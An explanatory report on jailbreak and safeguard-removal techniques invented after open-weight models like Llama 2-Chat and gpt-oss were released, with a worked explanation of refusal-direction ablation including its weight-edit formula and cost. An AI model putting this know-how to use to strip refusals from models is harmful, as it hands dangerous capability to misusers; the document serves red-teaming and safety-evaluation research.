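# Attack techniques invented after an open-weight model is released

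## What changes after a model's weights are published?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Developers usually train these models to decline harmful requests before releasing them, but people keep finding ways around that training, including some invented after release. Developers cannot recall a published model, so a method invented two years later can be used on every copy still in circulation. Anyone testing a model before release therefore has to ask whether testing can show how the model will hold up against future attacks, or only how well it resists known ones.

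A large language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and predicts the next word or fragment of a word. The weights are the numbers set during training, often many billions of them. The activations are the numbers the model computes for a particular input, so they change with each prompt while the weights stay the same. In the simplest picture, each layer multiplies a list of activations *h* by a table of weights *W* and passes the result to the next layer. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once, including the conversation so far.

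The main training run, over a vast body of text, gives a model its knowledge and most of its skills. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights by training on a smaller set of examples. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, for instance by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with polite refusals. The tendency to refuse is stored in *W* with everything else the model has learned, not in a separate safeguard, so anyone who can edit *W* can change that tendency.

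### Hosted models and downloaded copies

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, whether inside the weights or around them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards by how much control the developer needs over the place where the model runs. Developers can filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data or try to erase it from the model with later training. They can teach the model to refuse. They can also add filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs, or restrict who can use the model. These filters and access rules work only while the model runs on machines the provider controls, so a developer who publishes the weights has to rely on safeguards inside them.

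When a company hosts a model, users send text to its servers and get text back, so the company can watch for misuse, close accounts, retrain the model when a new attack appears, or withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when the paper was written. OpenAI could have stopped offering the file, but people would still have had the copies they had already downloaded.

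Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer change those copies, though users can change them as they like. The developer may publish an improved version, but an attacker has no reason to switch to it. Casper and colleagues add that users can trivially disable any filter shipped with the weights, and that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to switch off their safeguards.

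Hosted models are also vulnerable to jailbreaks, which get a model to comply with requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an interface, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Zhan and colleagues, who removed a closed model's protections this way. But a provider can inspect the training data that customers submit, and can close the service. Openness also has benefits, including safety research that outsiders could not do on a hosted system. The frozen copies are a growing concern because of their capability. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, with the gap narrowing.

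### Techniques, classes and threat models

Whether an attack counts as new depends on how finely one sorts attacks. An attack technique is one method of defeating a safeguard. An attack class is a group of techniques that need the same access and defeat safeguards by the same mechanism. A threat model is the stated set of assumptions about what an attacker can see and change, and what resources they can use.

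Meta released the chat model Llama 2-Chat 70B in July 2023. Lermen and colleagues undid its safety training with less than $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. The threat model here is an attacker who has the weights, can change them freely, and has about $200 to spend. The technique is low-cost fine-tuning, which belongs to the class of attacks that retrain the weights until the model stops refusing.

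Dombrowski and colleagues sort attacks on open-weight models into three groups, according to whether the attacker changes the input text, the weights *W*, or the activations *h* while the model is running. These groups match the simple picture of a layer. Many-shot prompting, which fills a long prompt with example dialogues in which the assistant complies, changes the input and so threatens hosted models as well. The other two groups need white-box access, meaning full access to weights and internal activations. The groups overlap somewhat, because some attacks change only the input but use the model's internals to search for text that works.

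By the end of 2023, Qi and colleagues had shown that fine-tuning a model on a few harmful examples, or even on harmless data, weakens refusal. Yang and colleagues had got a similar result with roughly a hundred examples. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues described refusal-direction ablation, which removes the one direction that carries refusal from a model's activations or weights and requires no training.

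Whether the 2024 method was a new kind of attack depends on how broadly attacks are classified. It was not new if the class is "any change to the weights", and a developer who had written in 2023 that refusal would not survive an attacker with the weights would have been right about it. It was new if "retrain the model" and "delete one direction" are separate classes. That distinction matters to anyone who relies on a particular defence, because a developer who had made a model hard to retrain, and had tested it only against retraining, would have had no assurance about a method that skips training. Broad classes seem more useful for predicting what attackers will eventually manage, while narrow ones seem more useful for judging whether a given defence will hold. Claims that testing "covers" future attacks often shift from one classification to the other.

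### Three effects of a later technique

A technique that appears after release can do one or more of three things. It can make a known bypass cheaper, defeat a safeguard that had held until then, or raise what the model can do. Dombrowski and colleagues supply a rough formula that helps to keep these apart. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability as a product:

effective capability = compliance rate × accuracy

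Effective capability is a model's accuracy multiplied by its compliance rate. Accuracy is its score on harmless multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, and compliance is how often it goes along with dangerous requests. A hypothetical model that scores 60% on the questions and complies 5% of the time has an effective capability of 0.03. If removing its refusals raises compliance to 95%, its effective capability rises to 0.57, though its knowledge hasn't changed. Researchers call this difference the safety gap, and in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families they found that it widened as models got larger. They present effective capability as a limited proxy. It treats willingness and knowledge as independent, and a multiple-choice score is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone through a long and messy project.

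A cheaper bypass may achieve no more than the older method, but more people can use it. Refusal-direction ablation is an example when compared with fine-tuning an undefended model. Dombrowski and colleagues note that it takes less computing because it needs no training run. Saving money on a $200 job doesn't matter to a well-funded attacker, but it may matter to the much larger number of people who would never have set up a training run.

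*Defeating a safeguard that had held* usually makes the model much more compliant, and if the safeguard worked by erasing knowledge, accuracy can come back as well. Researchers have restored supposedly erased capabilities by fine-tuning, and have extracted supposedly erased information by steering a model's activations as it runs. Evidence that a safeguard held covers only the attacks that somebody tried, so this effect causes the most trouble for testing before release.

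*Making the model more capable* need not involve any safeguard. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that capability gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as refining a model for specific tasks or letting it use more computing power while it generates an answer. People outside the company can also apply such techniques to a downloaded model. In the invented example, a better way of drawing out the model's abilities (called elicitation) that raised accuracy from 60% to 80% would take the stripped model from 0.57 to 0.76. The weights might still be the same ones that the developer tested.

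A single method can have several of these effects. For example, an attacker who fine-tunes a model on specialist material may remove its refusals and teach it that material in the same run.

### How researchers measure attack success

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate: the share of harmful test requests on which an attack gets a harmful answer, as scored by a judge. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) writes it as

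attack success rate = responses judged harmful under attack ÷ responses evaluated under attack

and pairs it with the rate for the same requests without any attack. The pairing matters because some models answer a good share of harmful requests when asked plainly. If a model complies with 30% of them unprompted and 35% under attack, the attack has achieved very little. The benchmark's authors also warn that many attacks come in adjustable families, so that one reported rate may describe a single configuration and not the best that the attack can do.

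An attack's reported success rate depends heavily on the judge, which is normally another language model or a simple rule. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) give the example of a request for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The model instead warned parents about the dangers of detergent. A rule that looks for stock refusal phrases at the start of a response scored this as a successful jailbreak because it found none. Davis and colleagues also ran five attacks on small open-weight models and scored the results with three different language models as judges. For one attack, which adds an optimised string of text to the request, the success rate was 6% with one judge and 88% with another. Some of that gap may come from the attack itself, since they reran it with each judge in the loop, and all the judges were small models.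 Even so, success rates from papers that used different judges seem very hard to compare.

Judge errors affect some attacks more than others. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels, drawn from a set of 6,642 responses, and found the judges only slightly better than chance. That finding needs some discounting because people labeled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The paper's more informative result concerns attacks that work by repetition. One such attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm over a thousand harmless answers is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The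 paper corrected for this by multiplying each success rate by the judge's precision, the fraction of flagged answers that really were harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved the repetition attack from strongest to weakest.

A model can comply with a request without giving the attacker anything useful. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published result in which translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time, but the full responses they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their scoring method gives zero for a refusal and otherwise averages two ratings, for how specific and how convincing the answer is. They also tested 37 jailbreaks on a model that had no refusal training left, so that differences between its answers would reflect ability, not refusal. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming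 refusal in other models tended to make its answers worse.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, put the loss on firmer ground by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse mathematics and biology questions, applied eight kinds of jailbreak, and marked the results. The jailbreak tax is the fraction of the original accuracy that goes missing:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy before − accuracy under jailbreak) ÷ accuracy before

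Jailbreaking can make a model less capable, a loss called the jailbreak tax. On mathematics, the tax reached 92% for some methods that got past the refusals almost every time, while many-shot prompting caused almost no loss. The tax also seems to depend on the model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that across Anthropic's hosted models it shrank from about a third of benchmark performance in the weakest to under a tenth in the strongest. A later technique can therefore be a large improvement for an attacker without changing the attack success rate, by leaving more of the model's ability intact.

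## Which attacks were invented after Llama 2 was released?

Llama 2-Chat, which Meta released in July 2023, is a good frozen model to follow because Meta described its safety testing in some detail and other researchers then attacked the model repeatedly. The versions discussed here have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B). Within eleven months of its release, researchers had published at least six techniques that got past the model's refusal training, none of which appears in Meta's account of its red teaming.

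### What Meta tested before release

Red teaming means having people try to provoke bad behaviour from a system so that its makers can fix it. *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) describes a series of such exercises at Meta involving more than 350 people. They were Meta employees, contract workers and people from outside vendors, and included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, misinformation, law and civil rights. They tried to get the model to help with criminal planning, human trafficking and drugs, and to produce sexual content, unqualified medical or financial advice and privacy violations. Separate tests asked whether the model could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Meta called the findings from these tests "marginal" and reported that it had mitigated them.

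The red teamers wrote their attacks by hand. They tried hypothetical questions, misspelled requests, long conversations and prompts in languages other than English, although they judged only English answers. Early versions of the model often complied when someone framed a harmful request as a creative-writing task. Meta used these failures as training data and tracked how many successful attacks one person could write in an hour. For the 7B model, that figure fell from 1.8 to 0.45.

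Meta then ran a final evaluation of Llama 2-Chat and other chat models on roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts, including 623 conversations with several turns. Three raters scored each answer. Llama 2-Chat broke the rules about as often as the other models, or less often, and all the models tended to do worse in longer conversations.

This work seems to have succeeded against the kind of attack that Meta tested. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports how often several attacks succeeded on HarmBench, a public set of harmful test requests with its own automated judge. Jailbreaks written by people succeeded against Llama 2-Chat 0.1% of the time at 7B, 0.6% at 13B and never at 70B, compared with 28% to 42% of the time against Alibaba's Qwen chat models. Part of Llama 2-Chat's resistance came from its default system prompt, the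 standing instructions that come before the user's text, which included explicit safety guidelines.

### Six techniques in eleven months

The first technique appeared in the same month as Llama 2. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used an automated search to find an adversarial suffix, a string of text that gets the model to comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it.

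Fine-tuning attacks followed in October. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, retrained the 7B model on as few as ten harmful examples. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, reported fine-tuning the largest version at low cost. That month, Huang and colleagues showed that an attacker could get harmful answers by changing the decoding settings, which control how software picks each next word from the model's predictions.

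In February 2024, Wei, Huang and colleagues deleted the small share of weights on which refusal seemed to depend (*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*). Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* made many-shot prompting public that April, and Arditi and colleagues published refusal-direction ablation in June.

| Published (months after release) | Technique | Access needed | Result on Llama 2-Chat | Reported by |
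|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 (0) | Optimised adversarial suffix | Weights for the search, then an ordinary prompt | 7B: 56% with a separate suffix for each request; 84% on new requests with one shared suffix | Zou and colleagues |
| October 2023 (3) | Fine-tuning on few examples | Weights | 7B: harmful answers up from 0.3% to 50% after 10 examples and 80% after 100 | Qi and colleagues |
| October 2023 (3) | Low-cost fine-tuning | Weights | 70B: refusals down to about 1% | Lermen and colleagues |
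| October 2023 (3) | Changed decoding settings | Control over how the software picks words | 7B: 91%, but only after removal of safety-related parts of the weights; no separate figure for the intact model | Wei and colleagues |
| February 2024 (7) | Removal of safety-critical neurons | Weights | Up from 0% to over 90% | Wei and colleagues |
| April 2024 (9) | Many-shot prompting | A long prompt | Worked on the 70B model; the rate depends on the number of examples in the prompt | Anthropic |
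| June 2024 (11) | Refusal-direction ablation | Weights | 7B: 22.6% with the default system prompt, 79.9% without; 70B: 4.4% and 62.9% | Arditi and colleagues |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the papers measured them differently. Qi and colleagues counted only answers that GPT-4 gave the worst of five scores, Lermen and colleagues counted refusals, and Wei and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase. Zou and colleagues reported 56% for suffixes tailored to each request on the 7B model, while the HarmBench figure for the same kind of attack on the same model is 34.5%.

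The gap between the two ablation figures comes from the system prompt. Arditi and colleagues point out that an attacker who holds the weights can leave it out, so the higher figure seems the better guide for a downloaded copy. The gap also means that some of the resistance in the HarmBench scores came from text that a user can delete.

Attacks on Llama 2-Chat do not appear to have grown steadily stronger over time. Three months after release, fine-tuning had already cut the 70B model's refusals to about 1%, so later techniques could improve very little by that measure. Ablation did remove the need for a training run and for examples of harmful answers. Wei and colleagues wrote that their method did not make jailbreaking much cheaper than fine-tuning already had. They also noted that Meta had published the base Llama 2 models, which never had refusal training. Anyone who wanted a Llama 2 that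 did not refuse could start from one of those, although base models are harder to use because they have not been trained to follow instructions. The later techniques therefore probably changed little for a determined attacker using Llama 2.

Many-shot prompting was the only technique that Meta's red teamers could have found by typing into a chat window. The other five needed the weights, an automated search or control over the software that runs the model.

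### How the suffix, decoding and neuron attacks worked

A chat model writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each new token depends on everything before it. If the answer starts by agreeing to a request, the rest usually carries on in the same way. The suffix attack exploits this tendency. Zou and colleagues chose an agreeing opening as the target and searched for the suffix that minimises

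loss = −log p(agreeing opening | request + suffix)

where p is the probability that the model gives to that opening. The search is hard because text comes in separate tokens, and nobody can nudge a word slightly to see whether the loss falls. Zou and colleagues used the gradient, which estimates how the loss would respond to each possible swap, to draw up a shortlist of replacements at every position in the suffix. They then ran the model on a random sample from the shortlist, kept the best swap and repeated the process.

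The attack's components were older. AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, had used gradients to choose tokens in much the same way, except that it picked one position in advance and tried replacements only there. Zou and colleagues credited AutoPrompt and ran it as a comparison. Against the 7B model, it succeeded 45% of the time when it searched separately for each request, and its shared suffix worked on 35% of new requests. A tester could therefore have used AutoPrompt to find a serious weakness before Meta released the model, but would still have needed the rest of Zou and colleagues' set-up, including the choice to target a reply that opens by agreeing.

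In June 2023, a month before Llama 2's release, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues came close to predicting the attack in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023). They tried two existing search methods on Vicuna, an open chat model, and neither succeeded more than 8% of the time. The methods also failed on test cases where the researchers knew, from brute-force search, that a working input existed. They concluded that the attacks were weak, so their failure did not prove that the model was robust. Their attacks worked better on models that accept images, because an attacker can adjust pixel values in tiny steps, and they conjectured that improved text attacks would give the same control over text-only models.

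The zero in the table is therefore based on the publication date, which overstates how new the suffix attack was. Zou and colleagues found their transferable suffixes using Vicuna and Guanaco, which both already existed, and shared preliminary results with Meta and three other companies before publishing. Much of the work must have been under way while Meta was preparing its release.

The decoding attack changes how each token is chosen, without changing the prompt or the weights. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and separate software picks one. The software can always take the most likely token, or it can sample with more or less randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. A developer who tests refusals under one rule learns little about the model's answers under another. The attacker can also draw several answers and keep the most harmful. Suppose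 a model complies 10% of the time on each draw, independently. The chance of at least one harmful answer in five draws is then 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Wei and colleagues used five draws in their version of the test, and also removed the system prompt and the markers that normally surround a user's message.

Part of this idea had already been published. In July 2023 Zou and colleagues mentioned that Google's PaLM-2 was more likely to give harmful answers at its default sampling settings than with randomness turned off, so they checked eight answers per request and counted a success if any was harmful. Touvron and colleagues at Meta had also run an experiment that would have been close to the decoding attack if they had used harmful requests. They varied the temperature over a wide range and drew 25 answers to each of a set of creative and factual prompts to see how much the answers differed.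 Their later rounds of training had made the factual answers much the same at any temperature.

Removing neurons exploits the fact that refusal depends on only a small part of *W*. Wei and colleagues estimated how much each weight *w* matters to a given behaviour with the score

importance = |*w* × ∂L/∂*w*|

where L is the model's loss on examples of that behaviour. The score approximates how much the loss would change if *w* were set to zero. They computed it on refusals of harmful requests, computed it again on ordinary instructions, and deleted the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary use. Deleting less than 3% of the weights was enough, and average accuracy on six standard tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the original 7B model. When they skipped the comparison and deleted the top refusal weights outright, accuracy fell to about 35%.

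The score came from a 2019 method for shrinking models by pruning unimportant weights. Using it to separate refusal from general ability was new. The reported success rate may be too high because it counts every answer without a refusal phrase, so rambling from a model with deleted weights would count as a success.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether freezing the weights they had identified as most important for safety would protect the model against fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the remaining weights on harmless instructions. With 100 examples and about two-thirds of the weights frozen, the model still answered 89% of harmful requests, compared with 94% when nothing was frozen. Fine-tuning had apparently bypassed the frozen weights. Freezing helped noticeably only when the fine-tuning used ten examples.

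### What researchers published against gpt-oss

In August 2025, two years after Llama 2, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, OpenAI had gone further than Meta by fine-tuning the larger model as a malicious user might, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that both models resisted known jailbreaks about as well as OpenAI's hosted model o4-mini.

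Users soon began posting jailbreaks for gpt-oss-20b. *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025), a study of the model, cites four informal write-ups that were online by 28 September 2025, less than two months after the model's release. Two concern removing the chat template, the fixed set of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. Refusal training uses text with these markers, which may be why text without them gets past the refusals. Wei and colleagues had already dropped Llama 2's markers in one test 18 months earlier.

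One of the two posts combines this with overriding the model's written reasoning. That is close to prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Prefilling relies on the same tendency as the suffix attack but is much easier for anyone running their own copy, because they can insert an agreeing opening directly. Zou and colleagues had to search for text that made such an opening likely. Carlini and colleagues had observed in June 2023 that a model whose answer begins with harmful text tends to continue it. Informal posts are weak evidence of how often such a method works, but they show how quickly people tried it.

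In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues at Cisco (2025) tested eight open-weight models against attacks spread over a conversation. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts, then had another model attack it over several turns, using tactics such as gradual escalation or splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces. Against gpt-oss-20b, single prompts succeeded 6.35% of the time and conversations 39.66%. Each of the five multi-turn tactics succeeded 36% to 43% of the time against this model, so no single tactic seems to explain the difference. Only one of the other seven models, a small one from Google, resisted conversations better than gpt-oss-20b, and conversations succeeded 93% of the time against the least resistant.

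Cisco, which produced these figures, sells security testing, and it used a language model to judge the results. It also counted some failures that have little to do with harmful knowledge, such as revealing a confidential system prompt. Some increase was to be expected, because an attacker who can see a refusal and try again has more chances than one who sends a single message. Meta had already tested multi-turn attacks in 2023 and found the same weakness to a smaller degree. Cisco added an automated attacker that adapts to the replies, and measured how much that matters for models released since.

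By October 2026, a fixed set of jailbreaks had little effect on the larger model. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, attacks raised the average rate of unsafe answers across all systems tested from 11.08% to 18.65%, but gpt-oss-120b's rate rose by only 3.3 percentage points. Three other systems, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked plainly. These results don't contradict Cisco's, since the two studies used different sizes of gpt-oss, different attacks and different judges. Still, resistance to a fixed set of prompts appears to be weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who adapts.

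Another technique from the same month needs the weights but no training or search. Before the first layer, a model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (2026) added tiny random changes to these numbers in GLM-4-9B. The model had refused the original request, but with the changes it gave an unsafe answer on some runs and a garbled answer or a reply in another language on others. This result doesn't show that the attack works on gpt-oss, but anyone with a copy of gpt-oss could try it. The mechanism resembles what Carlini and colleagues found with images, because someone running the model can adjust its input as finely as an image, while a user of a hosted model can send only whole tokens.

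### Why the list is hard to generalise from

Researchers paid unusual attention to Llama 2-Chat. Wei and colleagues said they tested only this family because few openly available models had strong safety training, and Qi and colleagues chose it to represent the state of the art in open models. The count of six techniques in eleven months therefore partly reflects how often researchers picked the model. A model with fewer known attacks may have had less scrutiny. On HarmBench, Qwen chat models answered between 7% and 9.5% of harmful requests with no attack at all, compared with at most 0.5% for Llama 2-Chat.

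Researchers also seldom publish attacks that fail, though Carlini and colleagues did so on purpose. Zou and colleagues reported that two of the older search methods they tried on the 7B model succeeded 1% of the time or less, but only because they wanted a comparison for their own method. The table lists successes but not the number of attempts, so it cannot show what share of new ideas work against a given model, or how long a safeguard typically lasts before one works.

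## How does removing the refusal direction work, and what did it change?

Refusal-direction ablation was the last of the six techniques that researchers published against Llama 2-Chat in its first eleven months. It was barely better than fine-tuning at getting harmful answers from that model, but it has spread widely. It needs no training run, and the mathematics is short enough to do by hand.

### Finding the direction and removing it

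Each layer in a chat model computes something from the list of activations it receives and adds the result back to that list. A single running list, called the residual stream, therefore passes through the whole model. It contains thousands of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. A good deal of research suggests that models represent many concepts as directions in that space, so that moving the point in a particular direction makes the model behave as if the text were, for example, more cheerful.

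Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction that goes with refusing. They ran each model on harmful requests and on harmless ones, recorded the activations, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as being written in English, and the subjects of individual requests largely average out. The result should mostly reflect the difference between requests the model refuses and requests it answers.

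Two numbers are enough to show the idea. Suppose the average activation is (4, 2) on harmful requests and (1, 2) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 0), which points along the first axis. Shrunk to length one it becomes (1, 0), written r̂. Ablation then removes from any activation *h* the part that lies along this direction:

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

The product h · r̂ measures how far *h* extends along r̂. For the activation (3, 4) it is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, so the formula subtracts 3 × (1, 0) and leaves (0, 4). The first number, which represented refusal in this example, is now zero, and the second is unchanged. In a real model the edit removes one dimension out of thousands. Arditi and colleagues applied it throughout the model because otherwise a later layer could write the direction back in.

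Editing activations this way requires software that intervenes every time the model runs. The same result is available from a single change to the weights, because everything in the residual stream got there when some table of weights wrote it there. If no table can write along r̂, the stream never acquires anything along r̂, and there is nothing to remove. The change to each table that writes to the stream is

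W′ = W − r̂ (r̂ᵀ W)

where r̂ᵀ W lists how much each column of *W* contributes along the direction. Take a table with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). Given the input (1, 1), it produces (3, 4). With r̂ = (1, 0), the formula turns the first row into zeros and leaves the second alone, so the same input now produces (0, 4), exactly what ablating the activation gave. No input can make the edited table write anything in the first position.

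The edited model is an ordinary file that runs in ordinary software. One person can make the edit and upload the result, and others can download and use it without knowing that a refusal direction exists.

### What Arditi and colleagues found in 13 models

The experiments covered 13 chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and 01.AI's Yi. Removing the direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The second result rules out the explanation that removing the direction simply damages the model until it can no longer produce a proper refusal.

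On HarmBench, the edit succeeded 22.6% of the time on Llama 2 7B with the model's default system prompt and 79.9% without it. The system prompt made little difference for the Qwen models, where the edit succeeded 78% to 84% of the time with it and 75% to 79% without. One possible explanation is that the edited Llama 2 could still follow its system prompt's explicit instruction to avoid harmful content. If so, the edit removed the model's trained habit of refusing but not its ability to decline when told to.

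After the edit, most models scored about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics. But scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people would answer with a popular falsehood. Arditi and colleagues point out that its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse, so some of the same mechanisms may be involved. They also note that Yang and colleagues had seen a similar drop after removing safeguards by fine-tuning.

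Dombrowski and colleagues roughly estimate effective capability as compliance multiplied by accuracy. In these terms, ablation greatly raises compliance and leaves accuracy nearly unchanged. Prompt-based jailbreaks often reduce accuracy more, and Nikolić and colleagues measured large losses, which they call the jailbreak tax.

Arditi and colleagues estimated that editing a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 in computing. Lermen and colleagues had estimated that fine-tuning a model of that size costs at most $200, so the cost fell by a factor of perhaps 40. The attacker also needs no example answers, only sets of harmful and harmless requests.

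The paper also connects ablation with the adversarial suffixes of July 2023. Arditi and colleagues examined the activations of a small Qwen model as it processed a request with such a suffix, and found that the suffix suppressed the refusal direction. An attack that changes only the text can therefore work through the same internal mechanism as one that changes only the weights. The two belong to separate classes if attacks are classified by the access they require, but a developer who understood why one worked would have had a strong hint about the other. The analysis covers one model and may not hold for every kind of suffix.

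Arditi and colleagues later presented the paper at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. They cautioned there that their results might not apply to models they had not tested, particularly larger and future ones.

### Refusal has more than one direction

Later work has complicated the paper's title claim, that a single direction mediates refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) pointed out that models may decline a request because it is dangerous, because it calls for an ability they lack, because it leaves out necessary information, or by mistake, when a harmless question sounds alarming. They sorted such cases into 11 categories and computed a direction for each by subtracting averages, as Arditi and colleagues did.

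The 11 directions differed from one another. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to 0. Directions for refusing harmful or inappropriate content resembled one another more than they resembled the directions for declining vague or impossible requests.

Yet adding any one of the 11 directions to the activations had almost the same effect. As the researchers added a direction more strongly, the model refused more harmful requests and also more harmless ones, in much the same proportion whichever direction they used. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Some directions produced a statement of policy, while others produced a request for clarification or a polite deflection.

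Removing a direction had less uniform effects. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction computed from unsafe requests, refusals of unsafe content fell sharply, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague, impossible, or treated the model as a person. When they instead removed a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories, refusals fell in every category in all three models they tested (the other two were Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B).

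To see why such different directions have similar effects, the researchers used sparse autoencoders on the Gemma and Llama models. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Many of the features active during refusal appeared in many categories, while a long tail of others belonged to particular styles of refusal. Pushing along any of the 11 directions probably changes the shared features, which would explain the similar effects.

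The evidence is modest. The models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The main test set has 200 prompts, which the researchers balanced so that the unmodified model got half of them wrong. An automated classifier identified refusals, with some checking by hand.

This complication matters less for attackers than for a theory of refusal. Most people who remove a model's refusals want it to answer unsafe requests, and removing one direction still achieves that. If they want it to stop refusing anything, removing the mixed direction seems to come close to that. The same result is discouraging for developers who hope to protect a model by giving different refusals different internal signatures, because a single subtraction could still remove what those signatures share. Researchers have also tried ablation on models built to resist tampering.

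### What a tester in mid-2023 could have known

The ideas behind ablation were public before Llama 2 was released. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues described steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that change a model's output when added to its activations. In May 2023, a group of researchers posted experiments online in which they steered GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, by adding the difference between its activations on two contrasting words, such as "Love" and "Hate". They released the work that August as a preprint, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), in which they stressed that the method needs only a single pair of prompts and no optimisation.

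Within weeks of Llama 2's release, Nina Panickssery, later one of Arditi's co-authors, applied the idea to refusal and described the experiment in a blog post, *Red teaming language models via activation engineering*. She collected questions that a model might decline, each with one answer that complied and one that did not, and computed a refusal vector from the difference. Subtracting it from the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat made the model offer opinions on political parties and repeat stereotypes, which it normally refused to do. The results were untidy. In one answer, the model said in the same sentence that it was just an AI and that it had many opinions about the Democratic party. Most of the questions were mild, and she reported no success rate.

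Panickssery proposed this as a way to test models, which makes her post unusually relevant to what Meta could have done. She hypothesised that if a small internal push easily produces bad behaviour, some ordinary prompt can probably produce it too. If so, testers could be more confident in a model that withstood such pushes than in one that had only withstood a list of prompts. The later finding that adversarial suffixes suppress the refusal direction gives her hypothesis some support. One reader asked in the comments how much safer a model should be considered if a push of a given strength fails to break it, but nobody in the thread offered a scale for this.

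Another commenter, who had worked on steering, thought the post was strong evidence that jailbreak vectors were possible. He was reassured that an attacker needs to modify activations while the model runs, which GPT-4 users cannot do, and said this had influenced his earlier decision to share steering research. His reasoning was sound for hosted models but did not apply to the model in the post, whose weights anyone could download.

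Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso, mentored by Panickssery, followed up late in 2023 with *Refusal mechanisms*, a post on the same 7B model. They used pairs of requests that differed only in the object requested, one dangerous and one harmless. They copied activations from the dangerous run into the harmless one and looked for the point at which the model began to refuse. Copying the outputs of only six attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) produced refusals or strange partial refusals. When they doubled the effect, the model refused to explain how to make a teddy bear, saying it could not help create a living being.

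From those six heads they extracted an average difference, which they already called a "refusal direction". Adding it made the model refuse to explain how to make a smoothie, and subtracting it made the model start to answer a request about weapons. They presented the results as preliminary, for one kind of refusal and mostly one prompt format. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, meanwhile turned the averaging into a general method for strengthening or weakening a behaviour in Llama 2 Chat. (Rimsky is Panickssery's former name.)

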